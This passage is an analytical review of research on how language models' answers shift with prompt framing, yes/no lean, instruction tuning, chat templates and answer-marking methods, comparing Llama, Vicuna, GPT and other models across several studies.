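| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two-thirds of the items but had almost no overall lean toward "yes" or "no", because its double "yes" and double "no" answers nearly cancelled out. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 contradicted themselves far less. With each task weighted by its number of items, about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's contradictions were a double "yes", while about four in five of GPT-5's were a double "no". Chance plays little part in the contradictions, since GPT-5-mini's answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items when it was asked the same question three times.

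Model size explains most of the difference in inconsistency. Llama's inconsistency rate fell from 66% at 1B parameters to 8% at 70B, close to GPT-4o's rate. Size doesn't explain the lean, which was about the same for Llama at 8B and 70B.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that Llama models tend to agree and GPT models tend to reject, and that these tendencies are intrinsic to each family. However, the large models lean only slightly, and other studies have found mixed evidence on whether these leans persist.

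Braun appears to contradict the finding for Llama, but part of its evidence does not support its conclusion. The study turned choices between two options, mostly about legal texts, into yes/no questions and concluded that both Llama and GPT-4o lean towards "no" in English. Part of the evidence came from asking "Do you disagree that...?", where "no" means accepting the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option 2,915 times out of 3,394 when the question was neutral, so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,915 times. Llama answered "no" 1,390 times, which is too few to show a lean towards "no".

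Pairing Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions and applying the formula above gives a lean of +13 points for Llama 3.1 8B, +15 for Llama 3.3 70B and −1 for GPT-4o in English. Braun's data therefore support a difference between the families in English, but not in Polish, where GPT-4o's lean was +16.

The direction also varies within the GPT family. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas. It separated three things that a "yes" combines: the word itself, its position in the list of options, and the verdict it expresses. It scored each from −1 to 1.

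Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when Huang compared "do you approve?" with "do you oppose?" (−0.08). When Huang labelled the answers A and B and balanced their order, the model favoured affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the ordinary comparison, but nearly all of that came from avoiding the word "yes" (−0.70) and from the order of the options (−0.21), rather than from a tendency to reject what the question proposed. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its pattern of bias.

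A fixed lean towards one answer can make a model less accurate when questions have right answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether one statement followed from another, for example whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. Most models favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic, and which one depended on the model. Only nine did better than chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

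### Do open models handle "should not" worse?

Small open models do differ on these framings, but the evidence doesn't extend to open models in general. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) put 14 moral dilemmas to 23 models and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model answered four versions of each proposal, 30 times per version.

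The table shows how often the models endorsed the action across all the dilemmas. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement.

| Proposal in the robbery dilemma | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| They should not rob the store | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| They should save her even if they must rob it | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
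| They should not save her if they must rob it | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

A model's fragility score is its highest endorsement rate minus its lowest, averaged over the dilemmas. The mean score was 0.79 for the open models, 0.41 for the US commercial models and 0.39 for the Chinese commercial models. But the individual scores listed in the paper average about 0.35 for each commercial group, which fits its claim that open models were more than twice as fragile.

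The fourth version inflates these scores because rejecting the claim that the parents should not save their daughter does not mean endorsing a robbery. Comparing only the first two versions is fairer, and the open models still moved by 51 points between them, compared with 15 for the US models and 4 for the Chinese ones.

Size explains this gap better than openness does. All eight models in the open group have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The seven in the Chinese group, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, also have downloadable weights, but they are far larger and were as consistent as the US models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is proprietary, scored 0.71, the same as Llama 3.2 3B.

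Size doesn't fully explain fragility either. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 16 models, found that the number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variation in fragility. Qwen3 8B, which has open weights, scored 0.34 in that audit, while the 7B model OLMo 3 had scored 1.00 in the first. In one direct comparison, reasoning lowered Grok 4.1's score from 0.47 to 0.20. Elkins and Chun say their data don't support general claims about open models, because the small ones also ran locally in compressed form.

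The companion audit also shows that high "endorsement" under "should not" often doesn't reflect support for the action. Human coders read 198 responses, 102 of which the scoring rule had marked as endorsements. They judged that 39 of those 102 didn't endorse the action, including 25 that opposed it. In nearly a third of the small open models' responses, the written reasoning contradicted the stated decision.

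The pattern is clearer with a signed measure, $a_0 + a_1 - 1$, where $a_0$ is how often a model agrees with "should" and $a_1$ is how often it agrees with "should not". This measure is zero for a consistent model and equals twice the lean defined above. It was −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. The small open models had mostly disagreed with both proposals, rather than coming to favour robbery when told not to rob.

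That is the opposite of the agreeable tendency that Hwang and colleagues attribute to Llama. Llama 3.2 1B, which was in both studies, leaned about −34 points on the moral proposals and +0.2 as a judge. So the direction in which a model leans on one kind of question may not hold on another.

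## Does instruction tuning, or its data, cause the differences?

Instruction tuning changes how a model reacts to framing, but the best controlled experiment suggests that the base model has more influence on which way the model's judgments lean. Comparing Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 can't establish either finding, because the three differ in nearly every part of their training.

### What differs between the three models

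| | Llama 2-Chat | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 | Llama 1 up to v1.3, Llama 2 in v1.5 | An unreleased model in the GPT-3.5 series |
| Size | 7B, 13B, 70B | 7B, 13B, 33B | Not disclosed |
| SFT data | 27,540 commissioned examples | About 70,000 ShareGPT conversations at first, 125,000 by v1.5 | Conversations written by trainers, number not disclosed |
| RLHF | 1.4 million comparisons | None | Yes, number of comparisons not disclosed |
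| Access | Open weights, the user applies the chat template | Open weights, the user applies the chat template | API, OpenAI applies the template |

Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5 at the same size are the closest pair because they share a base model. They still differ in SFT data, RLHF and safety training, and any of these could explain a difference in their scores.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers but is less robust to prompt changes than GPT-3.5, so tuning data alone doesn't seem to determine how a model reacts to framing. Vicuna was the least robust of the three models when Zhu and colleagues altered prompts, and added sentences stopped it from answering TruthfulQA questions that GPT-3.5 still answered. The different base models could also be responsible for this gap.

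Li and colleagues used Vicuna and Llama 2 to argue that training strategy affects how much adding emotional sentences to a prompt helps. They note that both are 13B models with the same architecture, yet Vicuna, which had no RLHF, gained 9.58 points from the best sentence, while Llama 2 gained 6.00.

The paper's list of models weakens the argument. It classes BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large with Vicuna as models trained with SFT but not RLHF, yet these two had the smallest gains of the six models, at 0.51 and 0.28.

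Whether Vicuna or Llama 2 gains more also depends on how the gain is measured. Li and colleagues tested six combinations of benchmark, prompt source and worked examples. Vicuna gained more than Llama 2 in five of the six when using the best sentence's score, but in only two when using the average across sentences. Vicuna's lead therefore comes mostly from picking the best of eleven scores.

Llama 2 and Vicuna may also have had different base models, since the paper names the latter only as Vicuna 13B, which could have been built on Llama 1. The two models also ran at different temperatures. Llama 2's score fell from 33.46 to 5.08 when the researchers added five worked examples, which looks more like a formatting or scoring problem than a lack of ability.

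### Swapping the tuning data

A fairer test varies the base model and the instruction data separately. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single request and answer, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. The released chat version of OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, and that of T5 on Flan. They tuned each base model on each dataset separately, which they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some of the starting values.

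They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. Most of the tests compare a neutral prompt with one that contains something known to sway people. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of resources to allocate, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate "more than 74%". In simplified form, the score is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

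where $a_1$ is the answer to the neutral prompt, $a_2$ the answer to the other one, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the same direction as people. Some of these tests add real information, so not all of them are framing changes in the strict sense.

Each model has a list of 32 scores, and two models are alike if their lists are close. If the tuning data causes the biases, models tuned on Tulu-2 should resemble each other even if their base models differ. If pretraining causes them, models with the same base should resemble each other even if their tuning data differs.

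| How the models are grouped | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by data, and only grouping by base model beat chance significantly on these 32 scores. An algorithm set to find two groups, given no information about how the models were made, also split them by base model, with two exceptions. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap a good deal.

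The averages for individual biases show why. The framing effect in the table is the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on whether they are presented as a gain or a loss, for example as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
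| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Changing the base model moved the framing effect score by almost 0.4, while changing the instruction-tuning data moved it by at most 0.05. The data had the larger effect on loss aversion, where both base models scored clearly higher after tuning on Tulu-2 than on Flan. Across all 32 biases, the base model, and therefore pretraining, had the larger effect on 18 and the tuning data on 13, with one tie.

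T5 is also larger than OLMo and has a different architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text a model learned from. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may preserve more of the base model than full fine-tuning does. Their three copies of T5 tuned on Flan averaged 0.11 on the framing effect, but the released version, which had full fine-tuning, scored 0.44. That is higher than the released OLMo's 0.35, so the contrast in the table's first row disappears in the released models.

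Chance in training also matters. The three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60 on the framing effect, although only the seed differed. Meta and LMSYS released only one copy of each version and size, so some of the difference between Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna may be due to chance, and retesting those copies would not reveal this.

### The same check with Vicuna

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had already fully fine-tuned. Three were based on Llama 2 7B, including Vicuna, and three on Mistral 7B. Within each set, some models were tuned on Tulu-2 and others on ShareGPT.

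The base model again mattered more than the instruction-tuning data. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base and 0.014 for grouping by data, and the main axis of variation separated the Llama 2 models from the Mistral ones. Training on ShareGPT did not give the Llama 2 and Mistral models a shared pattern of biases.

This is the most direct evidence on Vicuna's data, but it comes from only six models. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would occur by chance one time in ten. The check also left out Llama 2-Chat, so it can't show what RLHF adds.

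### Are chat models steadier than their base models?

Comparing chat models with their own base models should show whether tuning has a consistent effect on prompt sensitivity. Three studies have made this comparison, and their results conflict.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that almost all chat models were less sensitive to prompt format than their base models. They tested 50 open models, including some from the Llama 2 family, on multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed in details such as capitals and separators.

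Their measure looks at how a model arrives at its answer as well as at the answer itself. The researchers hide different sets of words in the question and options, and record how probable the correct answer is each time. From this they calculate what each combination of words contributes beyond its parts, as "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner. If a combination contributes $I$ with one format and $I'$ with another, its instability is

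$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|I| + |I'|\big)}$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 2 if the contribution changed sign. Averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model's contributions shifted a great deal. When the final answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions still changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

Qin and colleagues got the same result with paraphrased requests. They attribute it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but many chat models also go through RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also can't detect refusals, because it measures the probability of the correct answer, not the text the model generates.

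*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for models that the researchers tuned themselves. Conventional instruction tuning often made a base model more sensitive to spelling errors, rewordings and format changes. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive with every training dataset. The conventional method computes the training loss only on the reply, as LMSYS did for Vicuna. Weighting the prompt and the reply differently in the loss made the model less sensitive in 14 of 15 combinations of model and data.

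The third study used Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, paraphrased 1,000 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected 12 answers to each question. They split the variation in the answers into a part between paraphrases, $U_e$, and a part between repeated answers to the same paraphrase. Their measure is the first part as a share of the total, $U_t$:

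$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The baseline in the table is the value they expect from a model that ignores wording, and all figures are percentages.

| Paraphrases × answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
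| 3 × 4 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.9 |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 |

The chat model had a higher $\rho$ in all eight comparisons, and Cox and colleagues conclude that RLHF made it more sensitive to wording. But RLHF tends to make a model repeat the same answer to the same prompt. Because $\rho$ is the share of variation that comes from paraphrasing, less variation within each prompt raises it even if the paraphrases matter no more than before.

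The formula also gives a $\rho$ of 50% when a model gives the same answer all 12 times and both $U_e$ and $U_t$ are zero, even though the model's answers never varied. Suppose the chat model did this on 46% of Natural Questions and matched the baseline on the rest. Averaging over questions would then give 32.0% with two paraphrases and 36.5% with three, almost exactly the values in the table, and 41.0% with four, about 3 points too low. The result is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2-Chat's answers depend more on wording than the base model's do.

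### Sensitivity before and after fine-tuning

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after SFT. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Every training example carried the same instruction, and Choi then tested the model with ten new paraphrases of it. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores, each of which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model ranks relevant passages nearer the top.

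| Model | Before SFT | After SFT with a short instruction | After SFT with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The 8B model was already steady, and neither of its trained versions showed a change in sensitivity clearly different from zero. The gap between those two versions is more reliable, at 0.0103 (95% confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), so the wording of the training instruction can affect how steady a model becomes. Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller gap in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral 7B showed no gap.

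All of these models were already instruction-tuned chat models before the experiment. The experiment shows what happens when a developer specialises a chat model for one task, which is different from turning a base model into an assistant like Vicuna.

Choi also found that the apparent effect of tuning can depend on how the researcher reads the answer. On a product-search task, the 8B model's sensitivity rose with tuning from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 when the model wrote its answer freely. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Invalid answers can't explain the discrepancy, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time.

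### Why wording changes the output at all

Language models can be sensitive to wording without instruction tuning. Liu and Chu's *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (April 2026) traces this sensitivity through the layers of a network and finds the same pattern in the base models GPT-2 and Pythia.

At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. If two prompts with the same meaning have representations $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$, the difference in the log probability they give to the next token $y$ is approximately limited by

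$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to small changes in the representation, and the second is how far apart the two prompts are. An image classifier brings pictures of the same object closer together over most of its layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The output's sensitivity to small changes fell across the layers, but not enough to keep the limit low.

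A high limit allows a large change in the output but does not cause one. The approximation also works best when the two representations are close, and these were not. Within each model family, the limit rose with Zhuo and colleagues' PromptSensiScore, so it does track behaviour to some extent.

Liu and Chu also copied one prompt's representation into the model's processing of the other prompt and let the later layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, this reduced the average gap in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 is a factor of about 12 in probability, and a gap of 0.73 is a factor of about 2. Some reduction was almost inevitable, because the model computes its output from the representation they replaced.

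Typing errors usually changed the representation most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. In most models, the choice of prompt template accounted for more of the variation in the answer's score than the question did. These results don't predict which answer a given wording will make more likely, so they can't explain why two models lean towards opposite answers.

### Can both kinds of evidence be right?

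Instruction tuning may determine whether a model refuses or answers in the expected form, while pretraining shapes which way its judgments lean when it answers. That would explain why a threatening insult cut Llama 2-Chat's exam score by 23 points and its base model's by only 3, since refusals are the likely cause of the larger drop. It would also explain why Qin and colleagues, whose measure excludes refusals, found chat models steadier, and why Itzhak and colleagues found that models grouped by base model.

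Other results show that the division can't be that clean, because tuning must have changed more than the form of the answers. Choi's ranking scores came from the probabilities of two labels, so refusals and badly formed answers couldn't affect them, yet SFT still made the smaller models much steadier. Tjuatja and colleagues discarded invalid answers to their survey questions, but replacing "allow" with "forbid" still had large effects on the Llama 2 base models and no significant effects on the chat versions.

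The leans that Itzhak and colleagues trace to pretraining were also hard to see before tuning. On belief bias with valid arguments, the untuned OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. The released chat versions scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. Itzhak and colleagues assume that tuning brought out a hidden tendency left by pretraining, but they didn't observe that tendency directly. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that tuning affects the form of an answer and how strongly a lean shows, while the base model influences the lean's direction but doesn't determine it.

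Llama 2 7B would suit this test well, because researchers can still run the base model, Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5. They could repeat the rude exam prompts and read the probabilities of the four options directly, so that refusals could not affect the scores. If Llama 2-Chat still lost 20 points more than its base model, refusals would not explain the difference, and tuning would have changed the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

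To test the other half of the claim, researchers could tune Llama 2 and Mistral on ShareGPT and on a second dataset, with several seeds for each, and give all the models the same framings. If the ShareGPT models leaned the same way regardless of their base, the case for pretraining as the cause would fail. GPT-3.5 can't be part of either test because OpenAI never released the weights of the model or its base.

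## How much of the gap comes from the test rather than the model?

Much of the apparent gap between Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 could come from how researchers ran and marked the tests, but no study has measured how much for all three models. Two teams gave Llama 2 the same tasks with the same plain prompts and got scores that differed by 21 points, and by 54 points when the prompts included worked examples. Their GPT-3.5 scores differed by less than half a point. Vicuna's sensitivity is harder to attribute to the test.

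### Templates and length limits

A missing chat template or a tight limit on reply length can change a score by 50 points. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and marked a reply correct if it included any accepted answer. The original instruction asked for at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer. The researchers then changed the setup one step at a time.

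| Setup | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No template, replies cut at 15 tokens | 60.9 | 14.6 |
| Template, replies cut at 15 tokens | 9.1 | 67.5 |
| Template, replies cut at 100 tokens | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Same, with a reworded instruction | 81.3 | 87.0 |

Adding the template lowered Llama 2-Chat's score by 52 points, largely because the model began with phrases like "Here is the answer" and reached the output limit before answering. Llama 3's score rose by 53 points with its template. Without it, most of the model's replies were placeholders, such as a blank line followed by a fragment of the instruction.

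With the 100-token limit, about half of Llama 2-Chat's wrong replies contained "NO-RES", even though the answer was in the passage. The reworded instruction dropped both the "NO-RES" option and the five-token request. Llama 2-Chat led Llama 3 by 46 points in the first setup, but trailed by 58 in the second and by 6 in the last.

The test setup can also make irrelevant text look helpful. With the template and the 100-token limit, adding 14 random documents raised Llama 2-Chat's score from 54.7 to 68.9. With the reworded instruction, adding them lowered it from 81.3 to 78.9. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the documents seemed to help because they made cut-off replies and "NO-RES" less common. An emotional sentence could also raise a score by changing the form of the reply.

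Using the template can raise or lower a model's score. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that leaving it out lowered scores on a question-answering test by 6.0 points for Qwen3 8B and 5.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models.

A small coding mistake can also affect one model but not another. *Knowledge Packs* describes software that built the system and user parts of the template separately. On Llama 3.1, this added a second start-of-text marker and an empty system header, which lowered the score by another 1.5 points. Qwen's template didn't have the problem.

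### Two baselines for the same prompts

The studies of encouraging and discouraging sentences used the same 45 tasks, so their scores for the original prompts should be close. The table gives the 2023 score first and the 2024 score second.

| Model | Instruction Induction, zero-shot | Instruction Induction, few-shot | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 44.91, 43.64 | 41.29, 51.40 | 7.42, 15.44 |
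| Llama 2 | 33.46, 54.85 | 5.08, 59.39 | 0.06, 10.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.20, 75.49 | 75.66, 76.13 | 20.10, 18.85 |
| GPT-4 | 80.75, 80.84 | 82.13, 82.30 | 22.69, 22.47 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 25.25, 25.57 | 28.75, 28.14 | 4.66, 4.66 |

Llama 2's scores differed far more between the two papers than they did when any emotional sentence was added to the prompt. In both papers, adding such a sentence changed its average score on Instruction Induction by at most 6.3 points, and picking the best sentence for each task added at most 11.5.

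The mismatch also affects how the models compare. GPT-3.5's few-shot lead over Llama 2 was 71 points in the first study and 17 in the second. Without examples, Vicuna beat Llama 2 by 11 points in the first study and lost to it by 11 in the second.

The published settings don't explain the difference, so its cause is unknown. Li and colleagues ran the 13B version of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7, while Wang and colleagues used default settings and don't give the size. Neither paper's description of the setup mentions a chat template or an answer-extraction rule, which turns a model's free text into an answer that can be marked, and neither do the usage instructions that Wang and colleagues published with their code.

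Random variation can't explain a gap this large. When Li and colleagues retested the original prompts for *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, Llama 2 scored 34.09 without examples and 5.90 with them, almost the same as before. Something in their setup seems to have kept the scores low.

In that later paper, Llama 2 scored 60% without an example and 0% with one on a task that asks which of two sentences describes a cause. Copying out either sentence at random would score about 50%, so the marking rule probably rejected replies because of their form.

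The large mismatches affect only Llama 2 and Vicuna. Flan-T5-Large also has open weights, but it doesn't use a chat template, and its scores match to within a point. That pattern fits a template problem, but it would also fit if the second study had used a different size of Llama 2 and a different release of Vicuna.

GPT-3.5's results weren't always so stable. On TruthfulQA, its share of informative answers to the plain questions was 0.53 in the first study and 0.34 in the second. Vicuna's share of true answers was 0.77 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Wang and colleagues trained their own classifiers to mark these answers, which may explain part of the difference.

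### Chance differences

Scores also varied between runs of the original prompts, with no emotional sentence added. Across the three papers, GPT-3.5 scored between 75.20 and 75.81 zero-shot and between 75.66 and 77.50 few-shot. GPT-4 scored between 78.58 and 80.84 zero-shot. That 2.26-point range is larger than the 1.79 points GPT-4 lost on average with encouraging sentences, although OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 between the runs.

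Three of the Instruction Induction tasks are also very small, with only 25, 16 and 15 questions. Changing one answer on the smallest task moves its score by almost 7 points and the 24-task average by about 0.3.

The choice of prompts also adds error, even when a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) split a set of prompts in half and compared a model's results on one half with its results on the other. A standard comparison that averaged over the prompt settings named a winner 18.7% of the time, even though both sides were the same model.

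### Scores near zero or 100

A model that already fails a task can't get much worse, which can make it look steady. Li and colleagues placed upsetting text before several tasks. GPT-3.5's score for negating a sentence fell from 0.82 to 0.65, and its score for identifying a cause fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Llama 2's score fell from 0.01 to 0 on the negation task and stayed at 0 on the cause task.

GPT-3.5 scored 100% on adding two numbers with every combination of encouraging sentences that Li and colleagues tried, so the task couldn't show whether any of the sentences helped.

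One way to compare models with different starting scores is to use log-odds. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, the odds of a right answer are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5 and adds 0.41 to the log-odds. The same change in log-odds takes a model from 90% to only 93.1%. The log-odds scale therefore gives more weight to each percentage point gained near 0% or 100%.

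The table applies this to the gains from the best encouraging sentence on zero-shot Instruction Induction. The last column shows what share of the model's original errors disappeared.

| Model | Original score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 44.91 | 9.58 | 0.38 | 17% |
| Llama 2 | 33.46 | 6.00 | 0.26 | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.20 | 4.32 | 0.25 | 17% |
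| GPT-4 | 80.75 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 4% |

Llama 2 gained almost 40% more points than GPT-3.5. In log-odds, the two gained nearly the same amount, and Vicuna still gained clearly more. If we measure the share of errors removed, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are level and Llama 2 is well behind both. The ranking depends on the scale, and the experiment doesn't show which scale is right.

The pattern is the same with the average sentence instead of the best one, with log-odds gains of 0.23 for Vicuna, 0.11 for Llama 2 and 0.09 for GPT-3.5. In the few-shot test, the gains from the average discouraging sentence are 0.33, 0.27 and 0.25, respectively. Llama 2 is again close to GPT-3.5, although it gained 2 points more on the ordinary scale.

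Converting scores to log-odds can also widen the gap between models. With encouraging sentences in the few-shot test, Llama 2 rose from 5.08 to 8.20 and GPT-3.5 from 75.66 to 77.75. Llama 2 gained 3.12 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.09, but in log-odds the gains are 0.51 and 0.12. If Llama 2 scored 5.08 because the marking rule rejected its replies, its 0.51 gain is weak evidence of how it reacts to emotion.

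Another problem is that the published scores are averages over tasks. Suppose a model scores 95% on one task and 55% on another, for an average of 75%. Raising either score by 4 points brings the average to 77%, a gain of 0.11 in log-odds. But on the task itself, going from 95% to 99% is a gain of 1.65, while going from 55% to 59% is a gain of 0.16. A proper comparison would fit the change for each task or question.

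### Letting another model mark the answers

Replacing a rigid marking rule with a judge that reads the reply can remove most of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt framing. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Here, "template" means the wording and layout of the question, not the chat template.

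The original marking method for the three multiple-choice benchmarks compared the probabilities of the answer options. This is a poor measure if the model would normally begin its reply with something else. For example, one of the 12 templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the most probable first word may be "I". In that case, the method ranks options that are all improbable as the first word.

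In the alternative method, the models wrote out their replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.

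Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under every template. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Benchmark | Original marking | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
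| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | none available | 0.81 |

The middle column is the fair comparison for the multiple-choice tests, because the original method covered only the four open models. Adding the proprietary models raises the correlation partly because they score much higher, which makes the overall ranking easier to reproduce. The four open models' ranking on GPQA Diamond still changed a good deal.

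More flexible marking can also remedy this without using a model as the judge. The original marking for MATH already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and switching to a model judge barely changed the result.

The paper's appendix tests Llama 2-Chat 7B and an early Mistral model in the same way, without naming the benchmark.

| Model | Original marking: mean | Original marking: standard deviation | Judge: mean | Judge: standard deviation |
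|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 37.1 | 14.1 | 55.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 3.9 | 62.9 | 1.0 |

Llama 2-Chat's standard deviation was 10 points larger than Mistral's with the original marking, but less than 1 point larger with the judge. This is the most direct evidence that strict marking can exaggerate Llama 2-Chat's sensitivity compared with another model's, though Hua and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 or Vicuna.

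The newer open and proprietary models also look similar when a model judges their answers. On ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviations were 0.5 to 1.1 points for the open models and 0.4 to 0.5 for the proprietary ones. The choice of judge can matter when differences are this small. Gemini's standard deviation was 0.5 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 2.0 when it judged its own answers.

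Three students checked 3,600 of the replies by hand, and their majority verdicts mostly agreed with the judge's. Hua and colleagues take this to confirm that templates have minimal effect on whether an answer is correct. But at least one of the 12 templates changed the verdict on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

### Is a badly formatted answer still a failure?

A reply in the wrong form can be a failure, depending on who or what receives it. A person who asks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer and gets a full sentence can still find the answer, but a program that expects only the letter may stop working. For that program's developer, strict marking is the right measure, because a lenient judge would hide the problem.

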